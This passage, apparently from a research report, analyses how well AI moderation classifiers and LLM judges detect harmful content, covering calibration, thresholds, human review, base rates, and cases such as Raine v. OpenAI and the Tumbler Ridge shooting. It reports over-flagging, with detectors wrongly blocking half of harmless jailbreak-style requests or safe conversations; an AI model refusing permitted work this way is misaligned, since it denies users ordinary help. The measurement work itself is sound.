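Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose an evaluator's verdicts fall into two bins. The first has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, and 80% of them are right. The second has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.70, and 65% of them are right. The evaluator's ECE is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.11.

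The six general models in the main comparison in *Safety-Flag* were far too confident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) and found them overconfident too. The four guard models in Hu's test were better calibrated than the general models. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma, while the general models averaged 0.205.

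A low ECE does not make an evaluator safe to use. OLMo's ECE was 0.127, almost the lowest of the six general models, but it missed more than half of the harmful items. An overall ECE can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, so on a platform where nearly all posts are harmless, its overall ECE would be close to 0.73.

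### Temperature scaling

A developer can reduce overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which pulls all the scores towards 0.5. Let p be the probability that the model gives to flagging a text. The method converts p to log odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled texts. For Qwen2.5-32B, T was 5.9, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.69 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.31. Both stay on the same side of 0.5, so no verdict changes. An operator who uses a different threshold has to rescale it too, so a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.59.

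Hu fitted T on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. The table compares the results with confidence stated in words, for which the model rated its own certainty from 1 to 10:

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, after scaling | ECE, stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
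| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities for every model, but token probabilities were better calibrated after scaling for all models except OLMo. Token probabilities were also better at ranking verdicts from most to least likely to be right. Stated confidence is therefore mainly useful when a developer has no labelled texts for scaling, or when the supplier hides the token probabilities, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini. Hu also generated five answers and measured how often they agreed, but this agreement was worse than token probabilities at ranking errors for every model.

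Because half of the texts in this test were harmful, the fitted temperatures don't carry over directly to ordinary traffic. On such a test set, a calibrated score of 0.8 means a text has an 80% chance of being harmful. If only 3% of a platform's posts are harmful, the same score means a chance of about 11%.

### Sending uncertain texts to people

An operator can also use confidence to decide which texts a person should check. Hu measured the error rate on the items left to the model after setting aside the least confident fifth or half:

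| Model | Nothing set aside | Least confident fifth set aside | Least confident half set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

The average error rate fell from 26% to 15% when people judged the half of the items on which each model was less confident. The relative reduction was largest for Qwen2.5-32B, which already had the lowest error rate. Reviewers would see about 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but only 62% of OLMo's, compared with 50% if half of the items were chosen at random.

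OLMo's result shows that calibration and ranking are separate. A model that is right 68% of the time could report 68% confidence on every text and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help identify which texts to review. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A developer could instead combine several signals. *Safety-Flag* cites Bachar and colleagues (2026), who trained a separate model that uses both token probabilities and stated confidence to decide which texts to refer.

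Sending only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. Even Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 1 in 23 of the items it was most confident about. An operator can find these errors only by also having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Choosing between guard models and general judges

The evidence does not clearly favour either kind of evaluator. The guard models in *Safety-Flag* had fewer false alarms than the general models and were better calibrated, but two of the four missed far more harmful items. In *BELLS-O*, which compares 33 systems from 17 developers, the leaders of both kinds were about equally good at moderation. These are some of its results for chatbot answers:

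| Evaluator | Harmful answers caught | False-alarm rate | Seconds per answer | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general) | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (guard) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |

The differences in the first column are not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 costs 11 times as much as Qwen3Guard, and the gap widens if an operator processes answers in batches, which cuts Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.011.

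Specialised detectors wrongly flagged a median of 50% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while general models flagged 14%. The specialised detectors seem to react more to the jailbreak style than to what is being requested.

*BELLS-O* is close to the test needed to choose between classifiers and language model judges, because it runs both on the same items and reports what they cost. But its moderation texts are all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, which probably explains why its false-alarm rates are so much lower than those in *Safety-Flag*, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful. It also has only 300 harmless texts, so a model with no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. With 100 harmful requests per category, a 95% detection rate for self-harm has a margin of about ±4 points, which is too wide to separate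 the leading systems.

Synthetic test texts can also favour one evaluator. The researchers generated part of the test with a Mistral model, and in their first run the small Mistral evaluator scored highest, at about 97%. After they had another model reword the synthetic texts, its score dropped to 94%, while the other evaluators' scores barely changed.

A better test would run current guard models and general models on several thousand texts from real traffic, including harmless ones that are easy to mistake for harmful. *RealHarm* (2025) did part of this by testing ten moderation systems on conversations from real chatbot failures, along with safe conversations. Researchers should set every evaluator's threshold for the same false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and compare the miss rates for self-harm, sexual content and violence separately. Otherwise they may mistake a difference in thresholds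 for a difference in ability.

The comparison also requires weighing misses against false alarms. Hu combines them into a weighted error, R = (1 − r)a + rλm, where r is the share of texts that are harmful, a is the false alarm rate, m is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When misses and false alarms count equally and at most 5% of texts are harmful, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the models compared. However, at 5% its weighted error is 0.12, while flagging nothing would give 0.05. Any such test should therefore include flagging nothing as an option.

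Reviewers' time can easily cost more than running a model. At the prices in *BELLS-O*, checking 10,000 answers costs $9.50 with GPT-5.2 and $0.86 with Qwen3Guard. If a human review costs $0.50, GPT-5.2 would make up the difference by avoiding 18 unnecessary reviews. The benchmark cannot show whether it would, because neither model raised a false alarm on its clear-cut texts.

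## What decisions the scores can support

Even an accurate evaluator can be wrong in most of its alerts if the content it looks for is rare. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Among ten million users, a rate of 0.15% is 15,000 people. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It raises 13,500 correct alerts and 99,850 false ones, so about 12% of its alerts are right. It also misses 1,500 people. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

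Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alert. Let p be the share of alerts that are right, B the benefit of acting on a right one and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting on all of them does more good than harm if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

At 12%, the benefit has to be at least 7.4 times the harm. It probably is when the chatbot only adds a helpline number to its answer, since a user who doesn't need the number can ignore it. This is much less certain when the operator sends police to someone's home.

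### Moving the threshold

The table shows the same evaluator at four thresholds. Its figures are based on two bell curves of equal width, one for the scores of users at risk and one for the scores of other users. Real scores will match these curves only roughly.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | False-alarm rate | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
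| Very low | 99% | 10% | 14,850 | 998,500 | 1.5% |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 13,500 | 99,850 | 12% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 10,500 | 9,985 | 51% |
| Very high | 46% | 0.01% | 6,900 | 999 | 87% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low finds 3,000 more people and adds about 90,000 false alerts, or 30 for each extra person. Lowering it again to very low adds 666 false alerts for each extra person. These ratios are more useful to an operator than the average share of correct alerts, which understates how much worse the last step is.

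One evaluator's score can also trigger several actions, each at its own threshold. For example, a chatbot could show a helpline number when the score passes a low threshold and ask a person to read the conversation when it passes a higher one.

Ranking conversations for review requires less of the scores than any other use, because they only have to be in roughly the right order, not calibrated. If reviewers read the conversations of the 20,485 highest-scoring users, they find 10,500 people at risk, compared with about 31 if they choose the same number of users at random.

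Human review also makes the alerts more reliable. Suppose reviewers read every alert at the low threshold, recognise 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They pass on 12,825 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so 72% of the alerts they pass on are correct. At five minutes per conversation, this takes about 236 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. At that size, the same process would need about 21,000 reviewers, so a large operator has to raise the threshold or add a second automated check before human review.

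### Counting sensitive conversations

The same arithmetic makes it hard to count rare harms. The evaluator in the example flags 1.13% of users, which is 7.6 times the true rate. A much better evaluator that caught every at-risk user and had a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would still flag 0.15% of users if the true rate were 0.10%.

OpenAI's report also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI calls its figures current best estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. But it gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the figures might be. They are good evidence that ChatGPT has many users in distress, but they can't reliably show that the rate is 0.15% rather than 0.10% or 0.25%.

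OpenAI also measured how well ChatGPT answered these users. It wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers and graded the model against them in three ways. These are the results for suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate of undesired answers in real traffic | before the update | 65% lower |
| Automated grades on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | the previous GPT-5 | 91% of answers compliant, up from 77% |
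| Clinicians' grades on 630 answers | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |

The automated grades imply that undesired answers fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, close to the estimate for real traffic. The clinicians' result is harder to compare because its baseline is an older model.

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but doesn't correct it for chance. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians considered half of the answers undesirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if they considered only a fifth undesirable. So a compliance rate of 91% partly reflects whose view of a good answer went into the guides. The clinicians graded answers, so their agreement doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI detects users at risk.

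In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them to interpret a later chat that would look harmless on its own. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several chats, the share of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so the 39% rise could be from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to about 97%.

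The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because a mistaken summary can affect how ChatGPT treats the same person in later chats. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, which reduces the risk.

### Hiding posts: the Bluesky audit

A social network usually acts on a post rather than a person, so a mistake tends to do less damage. It can also choose a milder action for a less certain label. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled as porn or threats, but only adds a warning to posts labelled as self-harm or graphic media. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, researchers checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025, about 111 for each label. These are some of the results:

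| Label | Mostly applied by | Median delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | software | 5.5 seconds | 1.00 |
| Self-harm | software | 10.2 seconds | 0.92 |
| Sexual | software | 6.2 seconds | 0.86 |
| Graphic media | software | 4.9 seconds | 0.80 |
| Threat | people | 10.8 days | 0.89 |

Bluesky's moderation had a precision of 0.84 across all labels but a recall of only 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 41%. To measure recall, the researchers read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27. If Bluesky published only its precision, its moderation would look excellent, because precision doesn't count the harmful posts it missed.

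Most of the misses were posts that probably no moderator had seen. Of the 27 posts, 17 needed a label that people apply, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. Moderators mostly read posts that users report, so better scores would help with these posts only if Bluesky also used the scores to choose what moderators read. The software should have caught the other ten posts, and it caught six.

To find out why the software misses posts, the researchers applied Bluesky's published rules to 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones. The rules passed 289 of them, and the researchers judged 36 of those harmful. In 22 of these, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold, which is 0.96 for self-harm. In the other 14, the classifier had given a high score to a category that Bluesky had no rule for, such as suggestive content.

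A lower threshold would catch some of the 22 but cause more false alarms, and no threshold would catch the 14. The researchers describe the 22 as close misses, but the typical gap for self-harm was 0.21, so catching those posts might take a much lower threshold. The mix of causes could differ for text.

### Blocking a chatbot's answers: RealHarm

*RealHarm* is a better guide to blocking chatbot conversations, because its harmful examples come from documented failures. The researchers collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved and rewrote the chatbot's side of each to make a safe version. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general models on all 136. The table shows some of the results, with false-alarm rates worked out from the published counts:

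| System | Harmful conversations flagged | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12% | 0% |
| Llama Guard with a jailbreak detector | 43% | 18% |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general) | 88% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 90% | 7% |

None of the ten moderation systems would have been accurate enough to block conversations automatically. OpenAI's service missed nearly nine in ten harmful conversations. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, caught three-quarters of them but would also have blocked half of the safe ones.

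More than a third of the incidents reviewed in *RealHarm* involved misinformation, which a filter for sexual content, violence and self-harm isn't meant to catch. The detection rates therefore understate how well the filters handle those three categories. The general models had the advantage of reading whole conversations and of a prompt that listed types of harm derived from these same incidents. Because the test included only 68 safe conversations, a system that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag about 4% of safe conversations in use, far too many for a busy chatbot. The systems date from early 2025 or before, so an operator should repeat the test with current ones before ruling out automatic blocking.

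### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the *First Amended Complaint* in the lawsuit over his death, OpenAI's moderation system scored his messages in real time and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, a figure Fortune (2025) also reported. The complaint says that 181 of the messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that the number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

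The complaint also alleges that a photograph he sent on the day he died, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm.

If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI's system scored the photograph wrongly, and no change to the threshold would have corrected that. It also failed to act on the messages it flagged, although even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alerts about the same teenager. According to the complaint, some messages stated his intention outright, so a person reading them could have seen the danger without a score.

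Counting a user's flags can mislead because heavy users collect more false ones. According to the complaint, Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, or about 4,500 a week. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 23 flags a week even if every message were harmless. An operator should therefore consider the number of messages and how high the scores are, as well as the number of flags, and have a person read the flagged messages.

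According to the complaint, OpenAI claims in its documentation to detect self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. That proves little, because if 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a system that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged in general terms that its systems sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Adjusting thresholds would help with messages that score too low, but it would not make an operator act on the messages it flags.

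The courts have not settled what happened. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still pursuing their lawsuits in San Francisco in December 2026.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence and that she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban.

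OpenAI considered telling the police in June 2025 but decided that the account did not meet its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). A written rule for staff set this threshold, without using a score. The rule required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Geist, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

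So the software worked, and the dispute is about what people did afterwards. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The lawsuit alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The lawsuit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

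Outsiders cannot easily check whether the messages justified a referral. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

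After the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account to the police. Global News asked when the changes had taken effect but got no answer. The minister then asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026).

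A looser rule would have caught this account, but it could also have referred many harmless people. Suppose that 10 of 10 million users are planning an attack, and that an evaluator catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. It also flags about 1,000 people who are not planning anything, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. If reviewers confirm 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about 15% of the referrals are correct. These figures are invented, but mass shootings are so rare that most realistic figures give a similar result. To judge OpenAI's old rule fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked as alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

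### What the law requires operators to measure

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A platform that bases its error rate on successful appeals will count some wrongful removals but none of the harmful posts it missed. Bluesky, for example, could report a low error rate on this basis while missing most harmful posts.

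The Act also requires platforms to give a reason for each moderation decision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* notes that the most common reason in the EU's public database is "Other violation of provider's terms and services", from which researchers can learn almost nothing. The paper could measure Bluesky's recall only because Bluesky makes both its posts and its labels public.

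California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

The number of referrals doesn't measure how many people at risk were reached. In the example with ten million users, the low threshold produces more than five times as many referrals as the high threshold (113,350 compared with 20,485) but reaches only 29% more people at risk. Regulators would learn much more if operators also had people label a random sample of conversations and reported miss and false-alarm rates.

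### Whether to act on imperfect alerts

The first reason to act at the low threshold is that the evaluator identifies 13,500 of the 15,000 people who may be planning suicide. An operator that waits for near-certainty will fail to respond to more than half of them. Many responses also take little effort and are easy to reverse. A chatbot can ask how someone is, mention a helpline or decline to discuss suicide methods without telling anyone else.

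Privacy is the main argument on the other side, because every alert sent to a reviewer means that a stranger reads a private conversation. If false alarms fell on users at random, a weekly false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 41% of harmless users at least once in a year. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on a smaller group, such as novelists, nurses and people who talk about a past crisis. Some of them might stop confiding in the chatbot, including people who had no one else to talk to. An unexpected police visit can also frighten or endanger someone in distress.

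Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. His case is supported by the fact that nearly all automatic reports would be about harmless people. That is a weaker argument against referring a user to the police after a person has read the conversation, particularly if the user has named a target or a date.

Consent makes some alerts easier to defend. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to be told if the user seemed to need support. A false alarm would reach someone the user had picked, and might lead only to an awkward phone call. Alerts to parents are harder to defend because the teenager may not have agreed to them, and for some teenagers the parents are part of the problem. A trained reviewer should therefore read the conversation before anyone contacts the family, unless the danger is too urgent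 to wait.

It is still unclear how much good any of these alerts do. OpenAI's reports on sensitive conversations measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to users afterwards. The company could publish how many conversations its staff reviewed, how many they referred to families or the police, and how many of those referrals were justified. With those numbers, outsiders could estimate p for each kind of alert instead of assuming it.
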